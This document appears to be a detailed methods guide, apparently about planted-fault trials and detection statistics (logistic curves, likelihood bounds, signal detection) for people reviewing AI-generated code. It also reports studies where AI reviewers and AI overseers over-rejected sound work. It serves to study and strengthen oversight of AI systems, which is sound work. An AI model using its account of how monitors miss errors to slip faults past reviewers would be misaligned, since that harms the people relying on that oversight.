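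Pay during the trial should reward the same things as the reviewers' normal job. If the company judges reviewers by how many changes they clear, a trial that pays a bonus for each fault found would remove the pressure to approve changes quickly. If there were also no penalty for false alarms, reviewers would earn the most by rejecting everything. The simplest solution is to pay reviewers their normal wages and count the trial towards their normal targets.

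The Department of Defense recommends keeping a log of who inspected each specimen, in what order and when. For AI oversight, the log should also record:

- the name, version and settings of every AI tool that the reviewer used
- what the reviewer asked it and what it answered
- whether the reviewer saw its verdict before forming an opinion

These details matter because people can rely on an aid too much or too little. In another of Bertović's experiments, participants accepted some of an automated aid's mistakes and rejected some of its correct results. Telling them the aid was highly reliable did not change how they used it.

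The company should also avoid giving one office a new AI assistant and a new checklist while another keeps the old ones, because it could not tell which change made the difference. Spencer and colleagues recommend testing every combination when there are only a few. If the supplier updates the assistant during the trial, the company should analyse the results from before and after the update separately.

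### Planting errors in live work

A company can make a trial less artificial by planting errors in ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener that the weapon was a test, whether or not they reported it. Supervisors learn how many threats screeners catch during real shifts, and screeners get practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

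Suppose each of the company's 20 reviewers checks 100 changes a month, of which four are faulty. If the company adds one planted fault per reviewer each month, the share of faulty changes rises only from 4% to about 5%, and after six months the company has 120 results. If reviewers catch 65% of the planted faults but caught 80% of equally hard ones in the trial, the trial probably overstated their detection rate. The margin of error on the 65% would be about nine percentage points either way, and larger after allowing for differences among faults and among reviewers.

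Faults planted in code are real, unlike guns projected on a screen, which endanger nobody when missed. At a 65% catch rate, reviewers would approve 42 of the 120 planted faults. The company would need an automatic block that stops planted changes from reaching customers even after approval, and it should test the block before planting anything. Other programmers might also start building on a faulty change while it waits. In medicine or law, altering a real patient's scan or a client's contract would be indefensible, but researchers can avoid this by adding complete test cases, as Evans and colleagues did.

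People may also object to being tested without their agreement. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches with hidden flaws to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch them. They did not get the maintainers' consent. In April 2021, after more suspect patches arrived from the university, a senior maintainer banned its contributions, and volunteers had to re-examine about 190 earlier ones. The researchers withdrew their paper.

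An employer can get reviewers' consent without revealing when planted errors will appear. It can tell them that errors will be planted, who will see the results and how long the programme will last. It should also promise not to use individual results to discipline anyone, because reviewers who fear for their jobs may reject sound code to be safe or warn each other about the planted errors.

The company also has to choose between training its reviewers and measuring them. Revealing each planted fault immediately gives reviewers feedback, and frequent plants may keep them alert. Wolfe's group reduced misses in searches for rare targets by adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. But if planting improves detection, the company can't assume that its results will hold after planting stops.

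## Fitting the curve to caught-or-missed results

For each attempt in the trial, the code-review company records the reviewer, the planted error, its difficulty x, and whether the reviewer caught it. Suppose the company planted eight errors at each of five difficulties, and each of 20 reviewers attempted all 40. The results below are invented and tidier than real ones would be.

| Minutes to confirm | x | Caught | Missed | Detection rate | Odds of a catch | Log-odds |
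|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 152 | 8 | 95% | 19 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 141 | 19 | 88% | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 117 | 43 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 6 | 43 | 117 | 27% | 0.37 | −1.0 |

The odds of a catch are the number of catches divided by the number of misses. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

### From odds to a curve

A straight line describes detection rates poorly because it would go above 100% for easy errors and below zero for hard ones. The rates in the table don't follow a straight line either, dropping by 7 percentage points between 4 and 8 minutes and by 23 between 16 and 32.

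Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. In the table they fall by about 1 each time the confirmation time doubles, so a straight line suits them well. If p is the detection rate at difficulty x, the model is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β0 − β1x

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the detection rate:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β0 − β1x)))

This is the logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the item response model. β0 is the log-odds of catching a one-minute error (x = 0), and β1 is how far the log-odds fall with each doubling of the time. If β1 is 1, each doubling divides the odds by about 2.7.

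### Finding the most likely line

A reader could draw a line by eye through the five log-odds in the table, but a real trial might have 40 errors at 40 different difficulties. Sorting those errors into groups wastes information. Wide groups mix easy errors with hard ones, and narrow groups contain too few results to give a reliable rate.

Analysts look for the line that makes the actual results most probable. If a line predicts a detection rate of p for an error, a catch has probability p and a miss has probability 1 − p. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual results across all attempts gives the likelihood of that line.

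Suppose a reviewer catches errors of 4, 8 and 32 minutes and misses one of 64 minutes. On the line 5 − x, the likelihood is 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.31. On the lower line 3 − x, it is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.04. The first line makes these four results about seven times as probable. With hundreds of attempts the product becomes tiny, so software adds up logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = sum of ln(p) over the catches + sum of ln(1 − p) over the misses

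The best estimates of β0 and β1 make this sum as large as possible. No formula gives them directly, so software starts from a guess and improves it step by step until the curve's expected totals match the observed totals for both the number of catches and the difficulties of the caught errors. In the company's trial, reviewers made 533 catches, and the difficulties of the caught errors add up to 1,853. The line 5 − x gives expected totals of 533 and 1,854, so it is almost exactly the best fit.

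At h50 the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so x = 5 and h50 is 2^5 = 32 minutes. Finding h90 takes a few more steps:

- A detection rate of 90% means odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.
- The log-odds are ln 9 = 2.2.
- Setting 5 − x = 2.2 gives x = 2.8.
- 2^2.8 is about 7, so h90 is about 7 minutes.

### Putting a bound on h90

Another trial with the same reviewers would give a slightly different curve. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work*, a web page on crack-detection statistics, illustrates this with ten simulated trials of 60 results each, all based on the same true curve. Some of the fitted curves lie close to the true one and others do not. A company that runs one trial can't tell whether its fitted curve is close to the true one, so it needs a confidence bound.

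The quickest method is the Wald bound, which assumes that estimates from repeated trials would follow a bell curve and subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the best estimate. If a single reviewer tries each of the 40 errors once, with results that follow the line 5 − x, the standard error of x at h90 is about 0.72. The bound is then 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, and h90/95 is 3.1 minutes.

One can also calculate a Wald lower bound for the log-odds at every difficulty and find where that curve crosses 90%. With the same data, this gives 1.3 minutes. The two answers differ because the bell curve can't be a good approximation on both scales, and with only 40 results it may not be good on either.

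A likelihood-ratio bound avoids this choice. The analyst takes a possible value of h90, finds the slope that best fits the data for that value, and checks how far the likelihood falls below its maximum. The 95% lower bound is the lowest h90 that satisfies

2 × ln(maximum likelihood ÷ likelihood at this h90) ≤ 2.71

This means the likelihood is still at least about a quarter of its maximum. For the single reviewer, h90/95 is 1.9 minutes. This lower bound is much further from the best estimate than an upper bound would be, because a few dozen results can't easily rule out a shallow curve with a low h90.

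The Department of Defense reports the same lopsidedness in a trial with 92 cracks. The best estimate lies well away from the centre of the region of plausible values, so an ellipse centred on the estimate approximates that region poorly. Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022) report in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data* that Air Force studies commonly use Wald intervals, even though their samples are usually too small to justify the bell-curve assumption.

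Annis and Gandossi checked likelihood-ratio bounds by simulation. They repeatedly generated 10,000 trials of 61 cracks from a known curve, and a90/95 was larger than the true a90 in about 96% of them, slightly better than the intended 95%. The bounds are this reliable only if the logistic curve has the right shape and the attempts are independent, as they were in the simulation. If all 800 attempts in the company's trial were independent, h90/95 would be just under six minutes.

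### Ceilings

The logistic curve approaches 100% as errors get easier, so it can't describe reviewers who have a ceiling. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* warns that the standard model is wrong when random misses, unrelated to a flaw's size, keep the detection rate below 100%. A ceiling C can be added by multiplying the curve by it:

p = C ÷ (1 + e^(−(5 − x)))

With a ceiling of 95%, the logistic part has to reach 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947 for the detection rate to be 90%. That means odds of 18 instead of 9. Since ln 18 is 2.89, x is 5 − 2.89 = 2.11, and h90 is about 4.3 minutes instead of 7. The ceiling only lowers h50 from 32 minutes to 30.

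With a ceiling of 90%, the curve approaches 90% as errors get easier but never reaches it, so there is no useful h90, just as with a lower ceiling. But a logistic curve without a ceiling always has an h90, so ordinary software will report one even for reviewers who catch at most 85% of errors at any difficulty.

Annis and Gandossi cite estimates that human error limits detection in nuclear inspection to 99.5% or 99.9%. The limit may be much lower in AI oversight. In the study of data notebooks described earlier, each defect stated openly in the text was missed by at least six of the 20 reviewers.

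Ignoring a ceiling distorts the whole curve. Suppose the company tests equal numbers of errors at each step from one to 64 minutes, and its reviewers' results follow the line 5 − x with a 95% ceiling. A fit without the ceiling gives approximately 3.6 − 0.74x. This underestimates h90 as 3.7 minutes instead of 4.3, and overestimates the detection rate for one-minute errors as 97% instead of 94%.

Easy errors are needed to see a ceiling, but they help little in measuring the rest of the curve. The chance of catching a one-minute error is 99.3% on the line 5 − x and 98.2% on the shallower line 4 − 0.8x, so a catch hardly helps to choose between them. Annis and Gandossi likewise explain that an analyst learns very little from the finding of a large crack. A planner who wants the most precise slope on a fixed budget might therefore leave out the easiest errors.

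The company's trial shows the danger of doing so, because its easiest errors take four minutes to confirm. A slightly steeper curve with a 95% ceiling makes the results about a third as likely as the best fit does. That is above the cut-off of a quarter, so the company can't rule out such a ceiling, even though the line 5 − x fits almost perfectly. Including eight one-minute errors would have made the difference clear, because in 160 attempts at them the reviewers should miss about one without a ceiling and about eight with a 95% ceiling.

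### Floors

Lucky rejections call for a floor, as in the item response model. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound code, they will probably also reject around 10% of code whose fault is far too hard for them to find. With a floor F, the model becomes

p = F + (C − F) ÷ (1 + e^(−(5 − x)))

With a 10% floor and a 95% ceiling, the logistic part has to reach 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or odds of 16, and h90 is 4.7 minutes. Lucky rejections have raised h90 by 0.4 minutes, even though reviewers understand the code no better. The company can remove most of this floor by counting a catch only when the reviewer locates the fault.

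A floor also affects the fit at the other end of the curve. In a crack-detection example from Statistical Engineering's *POD Floor and Ceiling*, background noise made a handful of very small cracks register as hits. The standard model could fit those hits only with a shallow slope, which gave an a90/95 of 42. Adding a floor reduced it to 28. Leaving out the floor made the inspection look worse than it was in this example, but it could also hide how few of the hardest errors people really find.

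Spencer's *Identifying sources of variation for reliability analysis of field inspections* uses data from airframe inspections to argue for three or four parameters instead of the usual two. However, the Department of Defense recommends keeping an extra parameter only if it significantly improves the likelihood. By the usual 5% standard, a single extra parameter has to make the results about seven times as likely. If the company can't tell whether there is a ceiling, it should show how h90 changes under several plausible ceilings, because a ceiling can exist without being detected.

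### Differences between reviewers and between errors

The 800 attempts are not independent. Each reviewer made 40 of them, and each error accounts for 20. A weak reviewer will miss errors throughout the set, and most reviewers may miss an error that is harder than its confirmation time suggests. The model can include both kinds of difference:

log-odds of a catch = β0 − β1x + u + w

Here u is how much better or worse a reviewer is than a typical one, and w is how much easier or harder an error is than its x suggests. Both are random effects, which means the model treats the reviewers and errors in the trial as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. It usually assumes that u and w follow bell curves centred on zero.

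Suppose 5 − x describes a typical reviewer and a typical error, and u and w each have a standard deviation of 1. The company's trial would then support an h90/95 of less than five minutes for that typical case, compared with just under six if the attempts were independent. The figure is lower because 20 reviewers and 40 errors provide much less information than 800 unrelated attempts.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* applies a model of this kind to 60 people who monitored automated aids. The aids were initially right 75% or 90% of the time, and their reliability then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. The model estimated how large the drop had to be for half of the people to report a failure. This threshold fell as people monitored for longer, but after 80 and 100 trials it was still higher for the aid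 that had started at 90%. The study measures whether people notice that an aid has got worse, not whether they catch a particular error. It also tested only three sizes of drop, which is too few to show much about the shape of the curve or a possible ceiling.

When reviewers differ, the company can choose from more than one curve. The table assumes errors of typical difficulty for their x, no ceiling, and a standard deviation of 1 among reviewers.

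| Curve | h90 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reviewer | 7.0 minutes | How well does a reviewer of middling ability do? |
| Average over reviewers | 5.4 minutes | What share of errors will the team catch if its members divide the work evenly? |
| Reviewer at the 5th percentile | 2.2 minutes | How poor might the person checking a particular change be? |

At this end of the curve, differences between reviewers lower the average, just as differences between equally difficult errors do. On errors that the typical reviewer usually misses, the average is higher than the typical curve.

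A company concerned with how many faults reach its customers in total should use the average. It should also average over the differences between errors, which would lower h90 further. If one reviewer's decision could lead to a serious accident, the average isn't cautious enough. Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, make this point about nuclear inspection, where studies have often averaged the results of several teams even though some do worse than the average. They describe a proposal to use the 5th-percentile curve instead, which 95% of teams should match or beat. Koh (2018), in *Contributions to the design and analysis of nondestructive evaluation experiments*, shows how to estimate both the average and such percentiles from repeated hit/miss inspections, with an interval around each.

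A percentile curve needs its own confidence bound because the 5th percentile accounts for differences among reviewers but not for the company's uncertainty about those differences. Twenty reviewers include only about one person at or below the 5th percentile, so the estimate depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption.

### Signs of a bad fit

Software will often fit a curve to unsuitable data. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) lists checks that an analyst should make before using the curve. Most of them also apply to AI errors, although the curve runs in the opposite direction.

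| Sign | Likely causes | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| The detection rate rises with difficulty | Too few errors, a scale that doesn't predict detection, or hits and misses entered the wrong way round | Check the data entry, then the scale |
| The software doesn't converge, or takes more than 20 steps | No overlap in difficulty between caught and missed errors, or all caught, or all missed | Add errors in the range where people catch some and miss some |
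| Reviewers miss some of the easiest errors | A ceiling, a wrong label, or a reviewer who never saw the faulty code | Check the records, then fit a ceiling |
| The bounds flare out at the ends or are too wide to use | Too few errors, or difficulties bunched together | Add errors and spread their difficulties |

Convergence means that further steps no longer change the estimates. It fails when hits and misses separate completely. If a reviewer catches every error up to eight minutes and misses every error from 16 minutes upwards, making the curve steeper always improves the fit, so the best slope is infinite. Complete separation is most likely with a single reviewer and few errors. When Annis and Gandossi simulated trials of 31 cracks, their program kept stopping on data that the model couldn't fit. This happened in only about 0.4% of the trials, but they expect it to be much more common in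 practice, because a real experimenter doesn't know the curve in advance and so can't centre the crack sizes on it perfectly.

*Modern Design and Analysis For Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Studies* (Knott and Schubert Kabban, 2022) compared ordinary logistic regression with three alternatives for data with too little overlap. One of them, Firth's method, adds a small correction to the likelihood that reduces bias and keeps the slope finite. This can make an analysis usable, but the company would still need more errors between eight and 16 minutes to find where in that range the detection rate falls.

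A single miss on an easy error can have a large effect on the fit. On the line 5 − x, the chance of missing a one-minute error is 0.7%, and a miss there lowers the log-likelihood by 5, about as much as seven results at 32 minutes. The fitted curve therefore tends to become shallower, which gives the miss a higher probability. ASTM allows an analyst to remove a missed crack if something blocked it, since the inspector had no chance to find it. The equivalent in code review would be a file that failed to load. If the analyst finds no such reason, ASTM advises fitting the curve with and without the surprising result, and requires the report to include both versions.

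ASTM also recommends comparing the curve with the plain detection rates in groups of similar size, as in the table at the start of this section. If the curve passes 90% at seven minutes but reviewers caught only 80% of the errors between four and seven minutes, the model has the wrong shape, even if its bounds are narrow. ASTM allows the grouped rates only as a check on the fitted curve.

### When to use a different curve

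A link function transforms detection rates so that a straight line can describe them. The usual choice is log-odds. The main alternative, the probit, is based on the bell curve and gives almost the same result in the middle of the range. On the company's data, h90 is 6.9 minutes with the probit and 7.0 with log-odds. The two differ more where there are no data. The difficulty at which reviewers catch 99% of errors would be 1.3 minutes with log-odds and 2.0 with the probit, but the trial had no errors that easy. Annis and Gandossi prefer log-odds because the probit reacts too strongly to unexpected results near 0% and 100%.

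Both links give a symmetrical curve, which approaches 0% in the same way as it approaches 100%. Reviewers might instead catch nearly everything up to a certain difficulty, then drop off sharply but still find a few very hard errors. The complementary log-log link produces this lopsided shape:

p = 1 − e^(−e^(β0 − β1x))

The Department of Defense describes a case in which a symmetrical curve gave individual inspectors an a90 (the flaw size detected 90% of the time) of over an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches. Many hits on small flaws had distorted the curve. An asymmetrical link allows a lopsided curve, but that curve still goes to 0% and 100%, so the link can't replace a floor or a ceiling.

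Analysts choose the link with the smaller deviance, a measure of how far the results lie from the fitted curve. The same comparison can show whether to use difficulty itself or its logarithm. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, taking the logarithm of crack size raised a90/95 from 0.197 to 0.211 inches and made the fit worse. The handbook warns against trying different options in search of the most flattering a90/95. The company should pick its link before the trial and change it only if the checks show a clear misfit.

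If no standard link fits, the company can assume only that detection never improves as errors get harder. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve under that assumption by averaging neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order. If reviewers catch 90% of four-minute errors, 94% of eight-minute errors and 70% of 16-minute errors, with equal numbers of attempts, the fitted rates are 92%, 92% and 70%. This works well for a curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly, or one with two separate drops, provided there are many errors at each difficulty. With few errors, the steps mostly reflect chance. The method also gives no estimate for errors easier or harder than those tested. Between eight and 16 minutes, it only narrows the rate to between 92% and 70%, so h90 could be anywhere from eight to 16 minutes.

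## Using graded judgements and counting false alarms

If one reviewer hesitates before approving a faulty change and another approves it without hesitating, both count as misses in hit/miss data. The company could tell the two apart if reviewers also rated how suspicious each change looked.

### From an instrument's response to a detection curve

To analyse signal-response data, such as the voltages from an eddy-current probe, engineers begin by fitting a straight line to the readings. In an example from the Department of Defense, the reading rises steadily with the logarithm of the crack size a:

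response = β0 + β1 ln(a) + scatter

Cracks of equal size give different readings, and the analysis assumes that these scatter around the line in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation τ. The detection rate is the chance that a reading exceeds the decision threshold t:

POD(a) = Φ((β0 + β1 ln(a) − t) ÷ τ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. If cracks of a certain size give an average reading of 250 with a scatter of 50, and the threshold is 200, then the average is one standard deviation above the threshold and inspectors find Φ(1), or 84%, of those cracks.

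Meyer and colleagues give the same formula in a more compact form:

POD(a) = Φ((ln(a) − μ) ÷ σ), where μ = (t − β0) ÷ β1 and σ = τ ÷ β1

Here μ is the logarithm of the crack size that inspectors find half the time, and σ controls how gradually the curve rises. Changing the threshold moves the curve sideways without changing σ. The curve gets steeper only if the readings scatter less or respond more strongly to crack size.

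Some readings are too weak to distinguish from background noise, and others exceed the top of the instrument's range. Statisticians call these readings censored, because the analyst knows only that the true value lies beyond a limit. The analyst keeps every crack in the analysis, because dropping the weak readings would leave only the small cracks that happened to respond strongly and make the inspection look better at finding small cracks than it is. As with hit/miss data, the analyst then finds the most likely line, using the probability of the observed value for each recorded reading and the probability of falling beyond the limit for each censored one.

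The noise also determines the false-alarm rate. In the Department of Defense's example, an estimated 11% of background noise exceeds the threshold of 200, based on only eight noise readings. Pooling four inspections of the same 92 specimens lowers the estimate to 7%. The department considers both rates too high for a useful inspection and recommends reconsidering the threshold.

The department asks for at least 60 flaws in a hit/miss trial but only 40 in a signal-response trial, because readings carry more information than hits and misses.

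### A suspicion rating and two thresholds

In code review, the reviewer's suspicion can replace the probe's reading. Suppose the company's reviewers rate every change from 0 (certainly sound) to 100 (certainly faulty), and faulty code gets an average rating of 95 − 10x, where x is the difficulty of the fault, while sound code gets an average of 20. The scatter is 15 points in both cases. The table shows the results when ratings above 50 count as reports and when ratings above 35 do.

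| Code | x | Average rating | Reported at a threshold of 50 | Reported at a threshold of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that takes 4 minutes to confirm | 2 | 75 | 95% | 99.6% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 65 | 84% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 55 | 63% | 91% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 45 | 37% | 75% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 35 | 16% | 50% |
| Sound code | – | 20 | 2% | 16% |

For a 16-minute fault and a threshold of 50, the detection rate is Φ((55 − 50) ÷ 15) = Φ(0.33), or 63%. The false-alarm rate is the chance that sound code scores above 50. This threshold is two standard deviations above the average score for sound code, so the false-alarm rate is 2%.

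Lowering the threshold raises h90 from 6 minutes to 17. The reviewers understand the code no better than before, but they now need less suspicion to report a fault. A company could therefore nearly triple its h90 by telling reviewers to reject more, so an h90 is uninformative unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

The rating scale also censors the data at both ends. With these numbers, about 9% of the ratings for sound code would be below zero if the scale allowed it. The analyst should treat a rating of 0 as "0 or less" and a rating of 100 as "100 or more".

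### Whether ratings behave like readings

The Department of Defense sets four conditions for this analysis. The average response must follow a straight line, the scatter must be the same at every size, the observations must be uncorrelated, and the scatter must be normally distributed.

Suspicion ratings could easily violate these assumptions, because noticing a fault in code may be all or nothing. Suppose reviewers who spot a fault rate the code 90, and those who miss it rate the code 20, as they would sound code. As faults get harder to spot, the average rating falls steadily, but the scatter grows from about 15 points when 95% of reviewers spot the fault to 35 points when half do. When half spot it, the average rating is 55, so the formula with a threshold of 35 gives a detection rate of 72% instead of the true 50%.

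The company can check for this by plotting all the ratings at each difficulty, not only their averages. If the ratings form two clumps with little between them, any threshold in the gap gives the same hits and misses, so the ratings add nothing and the company should fit a hit/miss curve. For this reason, the company should always collect an ordinary verdict and the location of the fault along with the ratings.

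Reviewers also use scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 30. This makes ratings from the same person correlated. A random effect for each reviewer can account for this, as in the hit/miss model.

The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives little reason to expect that asking people about their confidence will help much. Programmers who had missed a silent defect were almost as confident as those who had repaired one. On a 5-point scale, those who missed it averaged 4.12 in the first round and 3.94 in the second, compared with 4.30 and 4.22 for those who repaired it. However, the question was about the finished code, and programmers who had just repaired a defect had good reason to be confident in it. A suspicion rating has to be about the agent's code as it arrived. It is still a bad sign that those who missed a defect had so little doubt, because a lower threshold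 helps only if people feel some suspicion about the faults they let through.

### Other things to ask or measure

It helps to ask reviewers for the probability that the code contains a fault, because the analyst can check those answers against the actual faults. About 30% of the changes that a reviewer rates at 30% should turn out to be faulty. Probabilities bunch up near 0% and 100%, so the analyst should convert them to log-odds before fitting a line.

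The company can use bets to find the same probability without asking reviewers for a number. It might offer a choice between £10 if the code proves faulty and a 30% chance of £10 whether or not it does. A reviewer who picks the first option thinks a fault is more than 30% likely. Repeating the choice with different percentages narrows down the probability, but it takes time and adds a reward for accuracy that reviewers don't have in their normal work.

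Dissanayake and colleagues also asked programmers how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Their ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a rating is informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who have just found a defect may also remember their checking as more thorough than it was.

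Thoroughness ratings can't replace suspicion ratings in the formula, because a reviewer can check sound code thoroughly and find nothing wrong with it. A better use of thoroughness ratings would be to send a change to a second reviewer when the first rates their check as less thorough than usual.

Time looks more promising, since programmers in the same study spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they recognized the defect, but time spent is partly a consequence of suspicion. Suppose 100 reviewers each read a faulty function for five minutes. Forty notice something odd and spend five more minutes confirming and repairing it, while the other 60 approve the code. Only the reviewers who spent ten minutes caught the fault, but making the other 60 spend ten minutes might not help any of them. The company would have to assign different time limits at random to find out how much extra time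 helps.

The programmers' other behaviour was less useful. They were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they repaired the defect and 43% on tasks where they did not, which may reflect reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful repairs from unsuccessful ones.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory gives each overseer two numbers: sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), for the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and the decision threshold, c, for the evidence needed before reporting a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard formulas, in which H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z is the inverse of Φ:

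d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. For the 16-minute faults in the table, the averages are 55 and 20 and the standard deviation is 15, so d′ is 35 ÷ 15 = 2.3 for both thresholds. The value of c is 0.83 with a threshold of 50 and −0.17 with a threshold of 35. A lower c means that people report faults more readily.

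Suppose Ana and Ben each catch 80% of the planted faults, but Ana wrongly rejects 5% of the sound code and Ben rejects 40%.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 5% | 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.1 | −0.29 |

If Ben raised his threshold for rejecting code until he rejected only 5% of sound code, his detection rate would be Φ(1.1 − 1.64), or about 29%. If the trial had included no sound code, the two reviewers would have appeared equally good.

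Counting false alarms can greatly change how AI reviewers compare. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test in which eight AI models reviewed code changes, including 47 with planted defects and 69 without. The model that caught the most defects found 46, but it also rejected 40 of the sound changes, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. A model that caught only 31 defects and rejected no sound changes would have a d′ of about 2.9. The label "sound" is itself open to question, because in every false rejection the reviewing model objected that the tests supplied with the code were inadequate, and a strict employer might agree.

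A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 false alarms out of 69 becomes 0.5 out of 70. With few items, this correction can strongly affect d′.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the theory's standard graph, shows how both rates change as the threshold varies. Yes-or-no verdicts give one point on the curve, while ratings give a point for every threshold on the scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one. In the rating example, that chance is 95% for 16-minute faults and 76% for 64-minute faults.

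The Department of Defense advises against ROC curves, which account for neither the size of flaws nor how common they are. The company can account for size by drawing a separate curve for each difficulty, or by plotting d′ against x. In the example, d′ falls from 3.7 at four minutes to 1.0 at 64 minutes, whatever threshold the reviewers use. The company needs a separate calculation to account for how common flaws are.

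### What false alarms cost

When faults are rare, even a good inspection produces mostly false alarms. The Department of Defense gives an example with 10,000 parts, of which 30 have a flaw. An inspection that detects 90% of the flawed parts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones gives 1,024 alarms, of which 27 are real. False alarms were a minor problem for radar operators in England during the Second World War, because most aircraft flying towards the coast in bomber formation were hostile.

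Suppose the company's reviewers check 1,000 changes, of which 40 have a 16-minute fault. With a threshold of 50, they catch 25 faults and raise 22 false alarms. With a threshold of 35, they catch 36 faults and raise 152 false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if missing a fault is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm, which wastes a programmer's time and delays a sound change. At the lower threshold, four in five alarms are also false, and programmers may stop taking them seriously.

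The best threshold depends on prevalence and on these costs. A reviewer should report a fault when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from faulty code as from sound code, where

β* = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Each cost is the difference between the right decision and the wrong one. The table applies this rule to the 16-minute faults.

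| Share of changes with a fault | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 48 | 69% | 3% |
| 4% | 24 | 37.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 4% | 100 | 28 | 96% | 29% |
| 25% | 24 | 24 | 98% | 39% |

In a trial where a quarter of the items are faulty, an ideal reviewer who considers one miss as bad as 24 false alarms would catch 98% of the faults. In ordinary work, where 4% of items are faulty, the same reviewer should catch 88%. Some of the low-prevalence effect, the drop in detection when faults are rare, may therefore be a sensible response to that rarity rather than a lapse of attention. This also means that ratings from the trial can help predict detection at work, provided the company applies the threshold reviewers use at work.

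Probability ratings need a similar adjustment. The odds of a fault before the reviewer looks are 1 to 3 in the trial and 1 to 24 at work, so they fall by a factor of eight. Evidence that justifies a rating of 50% in the trial therefore justifies only 11% at work. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests how well language models recognize AI-written text, uses this arithmetic as a benchmark. When the models are told that 80% of the texts are AI-written instead of 20%, their log-odds for every text should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The company could likewise tell reviewers different prevalences and measure how far their ratings move.

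Reviewers may weigh the consequences of their decisions differently from the company. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived consequences of errors and of stepping in affect how overseers interpret what they see. Reviewers who must explain every rejection but rarely hear about missed faults have good reason to set a high threshold for rejecting.

### AI designs that move the threshold

An AI tool can change how readily people report something without making them any better at recognizing it. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* by asking 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Of these, some saw only the recommendations, some also saw an explanation, and some also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A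 final group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

People who saw a recommendation had a lower c than people who worked alone. The difference was 0.19 when the recommendation came on its own, 0.21 when it came with the exploration tool and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. The group without recommendations did not differ significantly from people who worked alone. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the subject had a higher d′, but the recommendations shifted their thresholds no less than other people's.

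For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, lowering c by 0.34, from 0.50 to 0.16, would raise the detection rate from 69% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 12%. A company that counted only catches would credit its new tool with an improvement it could have got by asking reviewers to be more suspicious. The direction of the shift doesn't carry over to code review, because a lower threshold in this experiment meant accepting a theme on weaker evidence, not reporting an AI error. Each person also made only ten judgements in each phase, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in d′.

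Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used five language models as overseers instead of people and found a shift towards rejection. The models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements. The experimenters varied only the account of how the recommending assistant had worked, from no account to a detailed list of checks. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but in the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with a detailed one.

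Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant greatly reduced these false alarms, and the accounts hardly affected two of the five models. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a change of threshold. But detection was already so close to 100% that a lower threshold and a poorer ability to recognize correct work would both appear almost entirely as extra false alarms. To distinguish between them, a trial needs to include errors that overseers sometimes miss.

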